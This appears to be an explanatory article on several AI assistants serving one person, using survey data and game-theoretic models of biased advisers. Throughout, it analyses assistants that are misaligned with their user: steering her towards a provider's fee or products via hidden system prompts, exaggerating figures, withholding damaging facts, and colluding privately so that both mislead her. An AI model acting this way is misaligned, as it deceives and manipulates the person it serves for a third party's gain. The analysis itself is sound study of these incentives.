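# Several personal AI assistants serving one person: conflicting goals, conflicting advice and their effects

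## What it means to be served by several AI assistants

Assistant pluralism means that several AI assistants with different goals or viewpoints serve one person. This already happens when someone asks ChatGPT about a mortgage, reads the AI summary in a Google search on the same question, and then opens the chat window in their bank's app. Different companies built these three systems, with different training and instructions, so their answers can contradict one another and lead the person towards different decisions. If the systems can also book, pay or send messages, one can undo what another has started.

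An assistant is an AI system that advises a person or acts for them; one that only gives advice is an adviser. The user is the one person all the assistants serve, and who makes or authorises the decision. The provider is the company or body that trains or deploys an assistant and whose interests may shape it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, limited to agents that converse in ordinary language and plan and carry out actions for a user. It defines an assistant by what its designers intend it to do, so a system that sends an email its user never wanted is still an assistant, though a malfunctioning one. This suits the study of pluralism, because many of the interesting cases involve an assistant that falls short in some way but stays in use.

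Here, an assistant's goal is the outcome its behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not the user wants it. An assistant can have a goal in this sense without having inner wishes. If a shopping assistant's answers reliably lead to purchases from one retailer, those purchases are among its goals, even if nobody at the provider wrote that down. An assistant is misaligned when its goals differ from the user's. A viewpoint is the set of factual beliefs and values an assistant argues from. Assistants with the same goal can have different viewpoints. For example, two pension assistants may both steer the user towards a comfortable retirement, while one assumes returns of 7% a year and the other 4%.

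A bank and an estate agent may each deploy the same model under different instructions, and a person who uses both then has two assistants, so counting brands is not enough to tell whether someone has several. Opening the same chatbot in two windows does not add a second assistant, though the answers may differ somewhat at random.

### Arrangements that look similar

Many AI products split a job among several agents under an orchestrator, a program that assigns the tasks and combines the results. A travel product might use one agent for flights, another for hotels and a third to check the total against a budget. The user still has only one assistant, because one provider sets the goal for all the agents, and if the flight and hotel agents choose different dates, the orchestrator resolves the conflict before the user sees anything. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) make a similar distinction in *More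 Isn't Always Better*, which reports experiments on AI advice. Earlier work on ensembles showed people several models combined into one predictor, whereas these experiments present each AI as an independent adviser.

Assistants that serve different people can also interact. *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (Gabriel and Manzini, 2024), a short article that accompanied the longer study, gives the example of thousands of assistants that try to book the same service for their users at once and perhaps crash it. In that case many people want the same thing, and a good outcome is a fair division among them. In assistant pluralism, the assistants all serve one person, so conflicts come from the assistants, their providers, or tensions among the user's own aims, such as saving money and living somewhere pleasant.

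Assistant pluralism gives one person several assistants, but several people can also share one assistant. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when a system built around one primary user starts to involve others. Such a system may expose one person's stored data to another, or mistake a bystander's remark for the owner's instruction. In the review, a principal is a user whose objectives and authority an assistant should represent, so a family's shared assistant has several principals. Households will combine both arrangements.

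### Where different goals come from

Money is the most obvious source of conflicting goals. *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, a July 2026 article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, cites TechCrunch's figure that OpenAI was showing advertisements to an average of 17% of ChatGPT's daily users by May 2026. It also puts the share of Claude's users who pay for a subscription at 13%, the highest among the major assistants. A provider funded by advertising gains when the user clicks, and one funded by subscriptions gains when the user renews, but either can happen without the user having been well advised. Commercial ties may also matter. ChatGPT sends shoppers to Target, Walmart and Costco, while Amazon blocks ChatGPT's web crawlers, so ChatGPT and a rival with other partners may start the same search for a kettle at different shops. Whether such interests affect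 the advice itself is a separate, empirical question.

The company that deploys an assistant often did not train the underlying model. The deployer typically writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. A removals firm could use this prompt to instruct its assistant to favour the firm's own insurance. The user would then be dealing with both the trainer's and the deployer's interests in a single chat.

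Assistants with narrow roles will have different goals even when none of them acts in bad faith. Gabriel and colleagues place assistants on a continuum from specialists to generalists, with a surgical physician assistant near one end and a chief executive's personal assistant near the other. A good savings assistant will advise against the gym membership that a fitness assistant recommends, and a travel assistant will suggest a trip in a month when the savings assistant suggests staying home. Each may serve one of the user's aims faithfully, but none has the task of weighing those aims against each other.

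An assistant can also fail to match its user's goals even though it was trained to serve them. Providers commonly adjust a model using human judgements of its answers, and Chen and colleagues point out that this usually reduces the feedback to an aggregate or a single score. The model learns to suit a composite rater who may resemble no actual user. If one provider's raters reward caution and another's reward encouragement, the first model will be somewhat too cautious for a given person and the second somewhat too encouraging, though both companies meant to build the same helpful assistant. Such errors can offset each other only if they point in opposite directions.

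Some of these sources are easier for a user to detect than others. A fitness app's name reveals its goal, but a user cannot see the system prompt, and even the provider may not know about a bias from training.

### Four kinds of conflict

Ruth, a physiotherapist in Leeds, has a job offer from a hospital in Bristol. She talks it over with a general chatbot. She also has a savings assistant from her bank, an assistant from the jobs site where she found the post, and a travel assistant with permission to make bookings.

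**Facts.** The chatbot estimates the rent on a flat in Bristol at £1,500 a month and concludes that the move would leave Ruth better off. The savings assistant assumes £1,900 and concludes the opposite. Ruth can settle this by looking at current listings and working out her pay after tax. Some factual disputes can't be checked before she has to decide, such as whether the hospital will still fund the post in three years. For those, evidence can only help her estimate the odds.

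**Values.** Suppose both assistants now accept the £1,700 figure and agree that moving would leave her slightly poorer but with better prospects of promotion. The chatbot still favours the move and the savings assistant still opposes it. They disagree about how much a promotion is worth compared with money in the bank, so checking more listings won't settle the matter. Other facts, such as how often she would get back to see her father, can still inform her choice, but she has to decide how much each consideration matters to her.

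**Whose interest the advice serves.** The jobs site's assistant urges Ruth to accept by Friday because good posts go quickly. That may be true, but the hospital pays the site a fee when she signs. The contract between the site and the hospital would prove this, though Ruth is unlikely ever to see it. Even proof of the fee would not show that the advice is bad, since an adviser with a stake can still be right. It also would not settle how much loyalty the assistant owes her, which is a question of norms and law.

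**Actions.** Ruth's savings assistant moves £2,000 into an account with 90 days' notice on the same morning that her travel assistant tries to pay for a trial week in Bristol, and the payment fails. This is interference, in which one assistant's action undoes, blocks or degrades what another assistant or the user has under way. It has happened here even though neither assistant has contradicted the other. Logs can establish what happened and in what order, but Ruth or a coordinator has to decide which action should have given way. A coordinator is a person, rule or further AI system that merges the assistants' advice or decides which of them may act.

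When one assistant advises Ruth to go and another advises her to stay, she may not be able to tell whether they disagree over rent, the worth of a promotion or a concealed fee. She can partly separate these cases by giving every assistant the same figures and asking again. If the advice converges, the dispute was about facts. If it does not, more facts of that kind will probably not help, and she still cannot tell whether the assistants differ in values or in loyalty.

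### How many people use several assistants

Two American surveys from early 2026 measured the use of individual AI services. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February. Ipsos (2026) worked with the research group Epoch AI to poll 2,021 adults in March.

| Service | Gottfried and colleagues: ever use | Ipsos: used in the past week |
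|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 31% |
| Gemini | 24% | 21% |
| Copilot | 17% | 11% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 8% |
| Grok | 8% | 5% |
| Claude | 6% | 3% |
| Any chatbot or AI service | 49% | 50% |

These percentages give only a minimum for how many people use more than one chatbot. In the Pew data, the shares of adults using ChatGPT and Gemini add up to 68%, but only 49% of adults use any chatbot, so at least 19% must use both. That is nearly two in five chatbot users. This minimum is approximate because it assumes that nobody who said they didn't use chatbots later named one, and because Pew asked only half the sample about Gemini. The overlap is smaller over a single week. With the smaller services included, the Ipsos figures add up to about 1.7 services per user, compared with roughly 2.4 in the Pew figures.

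The only direct count is lower. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), a February brief from the app-data company Apptopia, reports that about 20% of AI users use at least two apps. But people also encounter many assistants without installing anything. Among Gemini users surveyed by Ipsos, 47% had seen an AI summary in ordinary Google results, while 39% had opened Gemini itself. Most Copilot users (61%) had encountered it inside another Microsoft product, and 55% of Meta AI users had encountered it inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger. A phone with Google search, WhatsApp and the ChatGPT app therefore has assistants from three providers, and its owner may have chosen only one of them. PYMNTS found that among people who use AI platforms, 73% of Android users and 49% of iPhone users use Gemini, a gap it attributes mainly to default placement.

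Use has grown since the winter. Edison Research, in SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026), put weekly use of any AI platform at 65% of American adults in May. Using data from the same tracker, PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* reports that Gemini rose from 25% to 38% between February and May, and Claude from 4% to 9%. People seem mostly to add new assistants to the ones they already use rather than switch. In a July comparison of the 30 days before and after people downloaded a second AI app, Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found that they spent more time in the first app afterwards in every pairing except ChatGPT users who added Claude, who spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. The comparison had no control group, so some of the increase may reflect people whose use of AI was already rising.

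People who have two assistants do not necessarily consult both on the same decision. In the closest evidence that they do, from PYMNTS, 66% of respondents used ChatGPT to manage their finances and 54% used Gemini. If both percentages refer to the same respondents, at least a fifth used both for money matters, but this does not show that anyone asked both the same question. Some interfaces are designed for that purpose. Tsuchiya and Baba describe workspaces such as TeamAI, where a user submits one prompt to several models in parallel and reads the answers side by side, for instance when writing or coding. Most people who compare assistants presumably get the answers minutes apart, after describing the situation differently to each.

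### How experiments on advice work

Research on how people use advice relies heavily on one design, the judge-adviser system. The participant, or judge, answers a question alone, then receives advice and gives a final answer. Without the initial answer, a researcher who sees a participant agree with an AI cannot tell whether the advice changed the participant's mind or matched what they already thought.

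Tsuchiya and Baba ran this design with 348 people and panels of one, three or five AI advisers. In one of their tasks participants read a short profile (age, occupation, weekly hours and so on) and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, read each adviser's prediction and explanation in turn, passed a check that they had read it, and then predicted and rated their confidence again. A participant who starts with the right answer and abandons it for wrong advice shows overreliance. One who starts wrong and sticks to it against right advice shows underreliance. Where the answer is a number, researchers often compute the weight of advice instead, the distance the participant moved divided by the distance to the advice:

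weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If Ruth guesses a rent of £1,400, hears £1,800 and settles on £1,500, she has given the advice a weight of 0.25.

The design is not fully realistic. People tend to overvalue their own estimates, and making them commit to one before they hear any advice may strengthen that tendency, whereas many users open an assistant because they have no answer yet. The advisers are also artificial. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, each was a decision tree, a simple predictive model, chosen because it got exactly 35 of 50 test cases right, and a language model put its reasons into sentences. The trees disagreed because each was trained on a different random sample of the data. None had anything to gain from the participant's answer, so they are a fair model of Ruth's quarrel over the rent but a poor one of the jobs site that wants her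 signature by Friday.

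## What theory says about listening to several biased advisers

Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled advisers that, like the jobs site, know more than the person they advise and have a stake in the decision. The models are games, and researchers look for an equilibrium, a pattern of advice and response in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. The advisers are usually lobbyists, sellers or committee members rather than AI systems. Whether several advisers serve a person better than one depends partly on whether they answer separately, whether the person can check their claims, and how much the person knows about their motives.

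### One adviser with a known bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies what economists now call cheap talk, meaning messages that bring the sender no direct loss and that the listener cannot check. In the standard example, the right choice for the user is a number θ, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the adviser knows θ. The user picks y and loses (y − θ)², while the adviser loses (y − θ − b)². The adviser therefore wants a choice higher than the right one by b. The user knows this bias.

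Suppose Ruth wants to know how much to spend on rent in Bristol. Let 0 stand for £1,000 a month and 1 for £2,000. A letting agent's assistant has the right figure for her, but its goal is for her to spend £100 more, so its bias, b, is 0.1. If Ruth believed its figures, it would add £100 to them. If she subtracted £100 to correct for this, it would add £200. Each further correction would lead it to add another £100, so no exact figure it gives can be credible.

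A vaguer message can be. Suppose the assistant says only "low" or "high", and the boundary between the two is a. Ruth responds to "low" with the middle of the lower band, a/2, and to "high" with the middle of the upper band, (1 + a)/2. When the right figure is exactly a, the assistant must like both responses equally, so its own favourite, a + b, must lie halfway between them:

a + b = (2a + 1)/4, which gives a = 1/2 − 2b

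With b = 0.1, the boundary between "low" and "high" is 0.3, or £1,300. Ruth spends £1,150 when she hears "low" and £1,650 when she hears "high". If the right figure is £1,300, the assistant would like her to spend £1,400, which is £250 from both amounts, so it has no reason to lie. If the right figure is below £1,300, it prefers that she spend £1,150, and if the figure is above £1,300, it prefers £1,650.

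By the same reasoning, when there are more than two bands, each is 4b wider than the one below it. N bands fit between 0 and 1 only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, so two bands are possible only if b is below 1/4. If b is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is one in which Ruth learns nothing and spends £1,500 whatever the assistant says. That outcome is also possible at smaller biases, because if she ignores the advice, the assistant has no reason to make it informative. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel's paper, found mistakes in the original proof that banded equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

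The table gives Ruth's typical error (the square root of her average squared error) in the most informative equilibrium. The last column shows her error if she spends whatever the assistant recommends, even above £2,000.

| Assistant's bias | Number of bands | Typical error if Ruth allows for the bias | Typical error if she just follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 7 | £57 | £10 |
| £50 | 3 | £126 | £50 |
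| £100 | 2 | £176 | £100 |
| £250 | 1 | £289 | £250 |
| £400 | 1 | £289 | £400 |

Ruth's suspicion protects her from being misled on average. With a £100 bias she spends £1,500 on average, which is also the average of the right figures. But her suspicion makes her spending less precise, and she would do better to follow the advice blindly as long as the bias is below about £289. She can't easily do this, because once she hears an exact figure she will want to subtract the bias, and the assistant can predict this. She would have to let the assistant decide or be someone who doesn't think about motives.

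The case for following advice blindly also depends on the letting agent wanting nearly what Ruth wants. The rent the agent prefers rises and falls with the rent that is right for her. But if a jobs site's goal is to get her to sign whether or not the job suits her, she can lose a great deal by taking its advice at face value.

### A second opinion on the same question

Suppose Ruth also consults another letting agent's assistant, which is biased towards her overspending by the same £100. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) modelled a decision maker who consults two experts in turn, with the second hearing the first one's advice. They proved that consulting both never helps when their biases point the same way. If the right figure is £1,400 and the first assistant says £1,500, the second has no incentive to correct the exaggeration because it has the same bias.

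This depends on the order of speaking. If the two assistants answer separately, Ruth can adopt a rule of believing the lower figure. When one assistant tells the truth, the other cannot raise her spending by naming a higher figure, and would do worse by naming a lower one. It is then an equilibrium for both to tell the truth, and Ruth learns the exact figure. But Battaglini (1999), an early draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, identifies two weaknesses. If the assistants can talk privately beforehand, they can agree to add £100 each, and neither gains by breaking the agreement. The rule also fails if the advisers sometimes make honest mistakes, however rarely. When the figures differ, Ruth then concludes that someone has made a mistake, but she can't assume it was the assistant with the higher figure. She will choose a figure between the two, which gives each assistant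 a reason to exaggerate.

Opposite biases are more useful. Krishna and Morgan proved that consulting two experts in turn always helps when one wants too much and the other too little. Suppose the letting assistant speaks first and Ruth's savings assistant, which would like her to spend £100 less than is right, then agrees or objects. If the letting assistant correctly says £1,600, the savings assistant would like £1,500, and would prefer any figure between £1,400 and £1,600 to £1,600 itself. Ruth learns nothing from an objection in that range, because the savings assistant would make it even if £1,600 were right. But it would gain nothing by proposing £1,400 or less if £1,600 were right. Ruth can therefore ignore smaller objections and believe any that are £200 or more below the original claim.

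Under this rule the letting assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. If the right figure is £1,600 and it reports £1,650, the savings assistant replies with £1,450 and Ruth believes the reply. That leaves the letting assistant further from its £1,700 target than if it had reported £1,600. The rule fails only for claims below £1,200, because a credible objection would have to name a figure under the £1,000 minimum. In that range Ruth learns only that the right figure is under £1,200. Her typical error falls from £176 with the letting assistant alone to about £26 with both.

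Krishna and Morgan showed that full disclosure is impossible when two biased experts speak only once each, one after the other, whichever way their biases point. If the biases are opposite, a longer debate can produce full disclosure, provided the first expert gets a chance to rebut the second. Each expert can then object to the other's claims.

All of this assumes that Ruth knows both biases and that neither assistant makes mistakes. In the example, an honest £50 mistake by the letting assistant leads her to spend £150 too little. Full disclosure is also possible when experts with opposite biases answer separately, provided half the range of possible answers is at least as large as the sum of the two biases. But Battaglini has a similar doubt about these equilibria, which he calls a theoretical possibility because they depend on contrived beliefs about what a disagreement means.

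Opposite biases aren't always better either. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* models a person who hands a decision to an expert instead of interpreting messages. In this model, a second expert can help even if it is at least as biased as the first, and the person does better with equal biases than with opposite ones.

### Questions with more than one part

Most real decisions have more than one dimension. When the US House of Representatives debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, environmental groups presented evidence almost entirely on health and pollution, and the car industry almost entirely on jobs. Battaglini opens his paper with this example, in which both lobbies were strongly biased but Congress still learned a good deal from the two together. The published version (2002) shows that two advisers can generally reveal everything when a question has several dimensions, however much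 their interests conflict with the user's.

Ruth now has to decide how much to spend on rent and how much on furniture. The letting assistant is biased towards overspending on rent but shares her goals on furniture. A furniture shop's assistant is biased towards overspending on furniture but shares her goals on rent. Ruth can ask the shop's assistant about rent and the letting assistant about furniture. Each then controls only the part of the decision on which its goals match hers, so it has no incentive to lie.

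The method still works when an adviser is biased on both items. Suppose the shop's assistant belongs to a firm that also lets flats and wants Ruth to overspend equally on rent and furniture. Ruth asks the letting assistant for the right total, and the shop's assistant how to divide it. The shop's firm gains nothing by shifting money between the two items, because what it gains on one it loses on the other. The letting assistant could inflate the total, but the shop's assistant has already fixed the rent, so any extra would go on furniture, which doesn't benefit the letting firm. In general, the user asks each adviser to choose from a range of options in which the adviser's favourite is also the user's.

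The result requires the biases to point in different directions. Two letting agents with identical interests don't meet this condition, though in the model even a slight difference between them is enough. How extreme the biases are does not matter. The advisers need not know each other's goals exactly, but Ruth has to know the direction of each bias. That is hard for someone who cannot see an assistant's system prompt, and harder still when the assistant has biases its provider doesn't know about.

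Separate questioning matters here as well. Suppose the combined firm's assistant hears the letting assistant's total before it answers. If the letting assistant inflates the total, the second assistant will divide the excess between rent and furniture, and both benefit. Battaglini shows in his draft that advisers who speak in turn still disclose everything if their biases are at right angles, as the pure rent and pure furniture biases are.

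Private talk between the advisers does less damage in this setting than it did with the two letting agents. Both advisers might prefer another outcome to the honest one, but if they agreed on it, at least one would gain by breaking the agreement. Battaglini proves this for quadratic losses and notes that it can fail for other preferences. His proof covers only informal agreements, so a contract or payment between two providers could still hold both advisers to a shared lie.

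### When the user cannot tell who is biased

In the models so far, Ruth fully knows her advisers' motives. Thordal-Le Quement drops that assumption in *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*. In his model, a person consults experts one after another, each at a cost, and cannot tell which are honest and which want to push the decision as high as possible. The person also cannot commit in advance to how many experts to consult.

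A biased expert may then give a moderate answer, as an honest one would, in the hope that the person will stop asking. This leads to what Thordal-Le Quement calls three curses: the person can end up worse off when there are more experts, when a larger share of them are honest, or when each consultation is cheaper. If people expect most experts to be honest, a biased one can pass as honest more easily, and if people can cheaply ask someone else, a biased expert has more reason to discourage them from doing so. These losses are not inevitable, but a second chatbot costs its user almost nothing, and according to the model, this may change what the first one has reason to say.

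### Checkable claims

Cheap talk models assume that advisers can say anything. In models of verifiable disclosure, advisers can withhold information but cannot lie, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains. For example, a jobs site with a hospital's audited staff rating could show or hide it but not change it.

A sceptical user can then learn everything from a single biased adviser. Suppose the rating runs from one to five stars, all equally likely, and the site wants Ruth to think well of the hospital. If the hospital has five stars, the site will show the rating. Ruth can therefore infer from a missing rating that the hospital has four stars or fewer. This gives the site a reason to show a four-star rating too, because Ruth would otherwise expect a lower one. The same reasoning applies to three stars and then two, so the site hides only a one-star rating, and Ruth can infer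 one star when she sees no rating.

The argument holds only if Ruth knows that a rating exists. Suppose half of all hospitals have no audit, and the site cannot prove that a hospital is one of them. A missing rating could then mean either that the hospital was never audited or that its site is hiding a low rating. The average quality of hospitals with no rating shown is about 2.6 stars, so sites hide ratings of one or two stars and show ratings of three or more. The argument also assumes that Ruth works out what a missing rating implies. A user who takes it to mean "probably average" will overrate every hospital whose low rating is hidden.

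Competition between advisers can make up for that. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that the user may need little or no prior knowledge or strategic sophistication if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. If one adviser leaves out a damaging fact, another has a reason to supply it. The key condition, in later work by Gentzkow and Kamenica, is that whatever the truth is, some adviser wants the user to know it. Ruth's current employer in Leeds would want to show her the Bristol hospital's one star. Jobs sites that earn a fee from the hospital would not, however many of them she used. Milgrom and Roberts also describe settings where the user needs both competition and scepticism.

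Disclosure can also burden an adviser, which may have to spend time assembling records or risk giving away a trade secret. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that a user can then be worse off with more advisers. They prove, roughly, that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects further evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. An adviser that thinks the user has drawn the wrong conclusion from its silence therefore expects the other advisers' evidence to correct some of the error, so it has less reason to disclose its own. When the burden comes from hiding or falsifying information instead, the effect can reverse, and one adviser's openness can encourage openness from the rest.

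### Advisers who commit in advance

In a third group of models, each adviser chooses a test or a reporting policy before knowing anything. The user sees that choice, and the adviser must report the result, whatever it is. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the one-adviser version, called Bayesian persuasion, in 2011.

Suppose 20 in every 100 posts on the jobs site would suit Ruth, and she accepts a post only if it has at least an even chance of suiting her. Without more information, she would refuse them all. The site designs a screening test that passes all 20 suitable posts and 20 of the 80 unsuitable ones. A post that passes has an even chance of suiting her, so she accepts all 40. The site has not lied and Ruth has reasoned correctly, but she is no better off than if she had stayed in Leeds, because a post with an even chance of suiting her is only just worth taking.

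If the employer in Leeds can run tests too, it will test the 40 posts that passed and expose the 20 bad ones, because it wants Ruth to stay. When both sides can run any test, including on each other's results, the only equilibrium is one in which Ruth learns everything. A second jobs site would have no reason to expose the bad posts, so with two sites Ruth could easily learn no more than she did from the first.

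Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, asked when competition of this kind can reduce what a person learns. Their example has two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the better one is more likely than not to be highly effective. Each firm can reveal how well its own drug works for each patient, or reveal nothing. These are their market shares, with firm 1's share first:

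| | Firm 2 reveals nothing | Firm 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 reveals nothing** | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| **Firm 1 reveals** | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each firm sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does, so patients learn nothing. If the firms colluded to maximise their combined sales, both would reveal, and patients would be better informed. If each firm could also publish trials of its rival's drug, it would gain by doing so, and full disclosure would become an equilibrium.

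Gentzkow and Kamenica derive a general condition under which competing advisers can never leave the user less informed than colluding ones would, whatever the advisers want. Whatever the others reveal, each adviser must be able to bring about alone any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. If this condition fails, competition leaves the user less informed for some set of adviser preferences. If it holds and all the advisers also have access to the same tests, adding another adviser or setting their interests further apart cannot reduce the information in the least informative equilibrium.

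The condition fails easily. For example, a bank's assistant may be able to document its own mortgage but not a competitor's. The condition also fails when each adviser can gather only a limited amount of evidence. In another of their examples, a food firm that uses genetically modified ingredients tests their safety as thoroughly as it can, while a rival that doesn't use them tests nothing, because consumers' doubts help its sales. If the two firms colluded, both would test.

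Several simplifying assumptions favour competition in this model. Tests cost nothing, everyone sees the results, and the advisers move at the same time. If they took turns, each might keep quiet to avoid prompting a rival to reveal something worse. The model also assumes that the user absorbs everything without effort, so no adviser can bury the others' information under useless messages. People reading three long chatbot answers are unlikely to absorb everything that easily.

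Other models suggest that competition can help even when advisers can describe only their own offers. In *Competitive Information Disclosure by Multiple Senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020), several similar rivals each choose how much to reveal about their own proposal, and they can reveal only part of the information. Each reveals more as the number of rivals grows, and disclosure becomes complete as that number approaches infinity. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl and colleagues, 2020), the user sees what each adviser has committed to and then deals with only one of them. If the advisers are even slightly unsure of one another's preferences, the user gets the full benefit of the information in every equilibrium. This result assumes that each adviser has some chance of sharing the user's goals completely. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel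 and colleagues, 2026) replaces that assumption with market alignment.

*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, a laboratory study by Wu and Ye, gives some support to this approach. They compared one committed adviser with two competing advisers who revealed information publicly and in turn. The lone adviser used a noisy test, much like the jobs site's, and the person receiving the advice went along with it. The two competitors revealed more in total. However, participants in such an experiment know the rules, including what each adviser stands to gain.

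### Why partisan advocates may search harder

In all these models the advisers either have their information already or can mostly get it without effort. If they have to work for it, a neutral adviser may have too little reason to look hard, as Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in 1999. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of the argument, an employer who cannot observe effort and can base pay only on the final decision does better with two opposed advocates than with one unbiased agent, because the advocates either produce more information or cost less.

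A simplified version shows why. A man is deciding whether to raise his pension contributions, cut them or leave them alone. He should leave them alone if there are good reasons on both sides or on neither. Looking for a reason on one side costs an adviser £100 of effort and succeeds 30% of the time, and the adviser can't invent reasons.

Suppose he hires one neutral adviser and pays a fee only if he changes his contributions. If the adviser searches one side, the chance of a fee is 30%. Searching both sides raises it only to 42%, because he changes nothing if the adviser finds a reason on each side. The second search costs the adviser £100, so the fee must be at least £833 for the extra 12 percentage points to cover it. At that fee, he pays an average of £350 for £200 of work. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no fee would persuade the adviser to search both sides.

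Suppose he instead hires one advocate for raising contributions and one for cutting them, and pays each only if the decision goes its way. An advocate who searches has a 21% chance of winning (a 30% chance of finding a reason, times a 70% chance that the opponent finds none). A fee of £476 is enough to make searching worthwhile, and he pays £200 in total on average. The neutral adviser cost more because a second discovery could cancel the first and lose it the fee. An advocate's own search can't do this, because it looks for reasons on only one side.

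The saving disappears if the user can observe effort and pay for it directly. The advocates can also undermine it by privately agreeing that only one of them will search and that they will share the fee. They then expect £143 for £100 of work, instead of £200 for £200 of work. The user hears only one side of the case and may think there was nothing to say for the other.

A single biased adviser can also be useful when information takes effort to gather. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016) show in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* that a user can make more precise decisions with a biased expert's advice than with their own research, even if the expert is no better at research. They also find that asking the expert for advice often works better than letting the expert decide. This contrasts with the rent example, where the letting assistant already knew the answer.

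### Conditions and outcomes

| Situation | What the user can learn | When this fails |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, uncheckable claims | A rough range, or nothing once b reaches 1/4 | The user does not know the bias |
| Two advisers with biases in the same direction | No more than from one if they speak in turn; possibly everything if they answer separately | The advisers talk privately or make mistakes |
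| Two advisers with opposite biases | More than from one, and possibly everything with a rebuttal | The user misjudges a bias, or an adviser makes a mistake |
| A question with several dimensions | Everything, if the biases point in different directions | The biases coincide, or the advisers can enforce a deal |
| Checkable claims | Everything, if the user is sceptical or someone always wants the truth known | Disclosure is costly, or the user cannot tell whether evidence exists |
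| Advisers who commit in advance | At least as much as if they colluded | Each adviser can reveal only part of the evidence |
| Opposed advocates who must search | More evidence, or the same evidence for less pay | The advocates agree not to search |

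## The argument that competing misaligned assistants can serve the user well

Collina and colleagues prove that several misaligned assistants can together serve a person about as well as one perfectly aligned assistant, in a market where the assistants' biases roughly cancel out and every provider takes its rivals into account. The result doesn't require any provider to succeed at alignment, or even to want to. They made the argument in September 2025 and revised it in February 2026. It builds on the models in which advisers commit to a policy in advance, but it replaces the single report with a conversation and lets the user have information of her own.

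### The order of play

In the paper's leading example, a doctor chooses treatments with the help of assistants that drug companies own or sponsor. The game runs as follows:

1. All the providers choose a conversation rule at the same time. The rule fixes how an assistant will reply at any point in any conversation, given what it knows. A company makes such a choice when it deploys a trained model with a fixed system prompt.
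2. The doctor learns the rules. She then plans how she will question the assistants and how she will act on their answers.
3. A patient arrives. The doctor sees some facts, such as the symptoms, and all the assistants see another set, such as patterns in trial data.
4. The doctor holds private conversations with the assistants in parallel, for a limited number of rounds. She may show one assistant's answer to another and ask for a critique.
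5. She chooses a treatment. All the payoffs depend only on her choice and on the true state of the world.

A provider here cares only about what the doctor does and gains nothing from being consulted or believed. In AI debate, a safety proposal that Irving, Christiano and Amodei made in 2018, each of the two agents instead has the sole goal of being declared the winner.

### Market alignment

Let u(a, y) be what action a is worth to the user when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be what it is worth to assistant i's provider, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Market alignment holds with error ε if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and together equal to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

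|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The condition requires some weighted average of the providers' goals to stay within ε of the user's own. The constant c removes any bonus a provider gets regardless of what the user does, since such a bonus gives the provider no reason to slant its advice. Nobody has to know the weights, which appear only in the proof. Some weights can be zero, so adding a badly biased provider does not break the condition.

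Collina and colleagues give two main reasons to expect it to hold. The first is commercial rivalry. If each drug has one maker and every maker sponsors an assistant, the assistants' biases can cancel exactly. The second is random error. If every provider tries to match the user's goals but misses at random, the average of many assistants will be close to those goals, even if each assistant is far from them.

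The argument from noise needs a large market. Collina and colleagues show that the error stays below ε with probability 1 − δ if the number of assistants exceeds

[ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ] ÷ 2ε²

For a choice between two actions in two possible states, keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95% probability requires 254 assistants. With six assistants, the lowest limit the formula gives is 0.65, which is too high to be useful on a scale from 0 to 1. Small errors would average out faster than in this worst case, but only if the providers made them independently.

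### Two drugs, each with a sponsor

Suppose the doctor must choose between two drugs, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The right drug is worth 0.6 to her and the wrong one 0.4. Each drug's maker sponsors an assistant that knows which drug is right. Each assistant's payoff equals the doctor's, plus 0.3 if she chooses its sponsor's drug or minus 0.3 if she chooses the rival's. The biases cancel, so the average of the assistants' payoffs equals hers and ε is zero.

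If neither assistant reveals anything, she has no reason to prefer either drug. Say she takes drug 1. Her average payoff is 0.5, the first assistant gets 0.8 and the second gets 0.2. If either assistant reveals the truth, she takes each drug half the time and all three get 0.6. The second assistant therefore reveals the truth, and the first can't stop it.

This would happen with any other arrangement that left her below 0.6. The assistants' payoffs always add up to twice hers, so at least one of them would also get less than 0.6 and would gain by revealing the truth.

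The user might also be able to choose a generic drug that nobody sponsors. If each assistant gets a bonus of 0.3 for its own brand and no penalty for anything else, the average bonus is 0.15 on either brand and zero on the generic. A constant can at best split that difference, so ε is 0.075. As the next part shows, the theorem's guarantee still holds if the user loses up to 2ε, which is 0.15. But knowing the truth is worth only 0.1 more to her than choosing a brand blindly, so the theorem guarantees her less than she could get from a blind choice.

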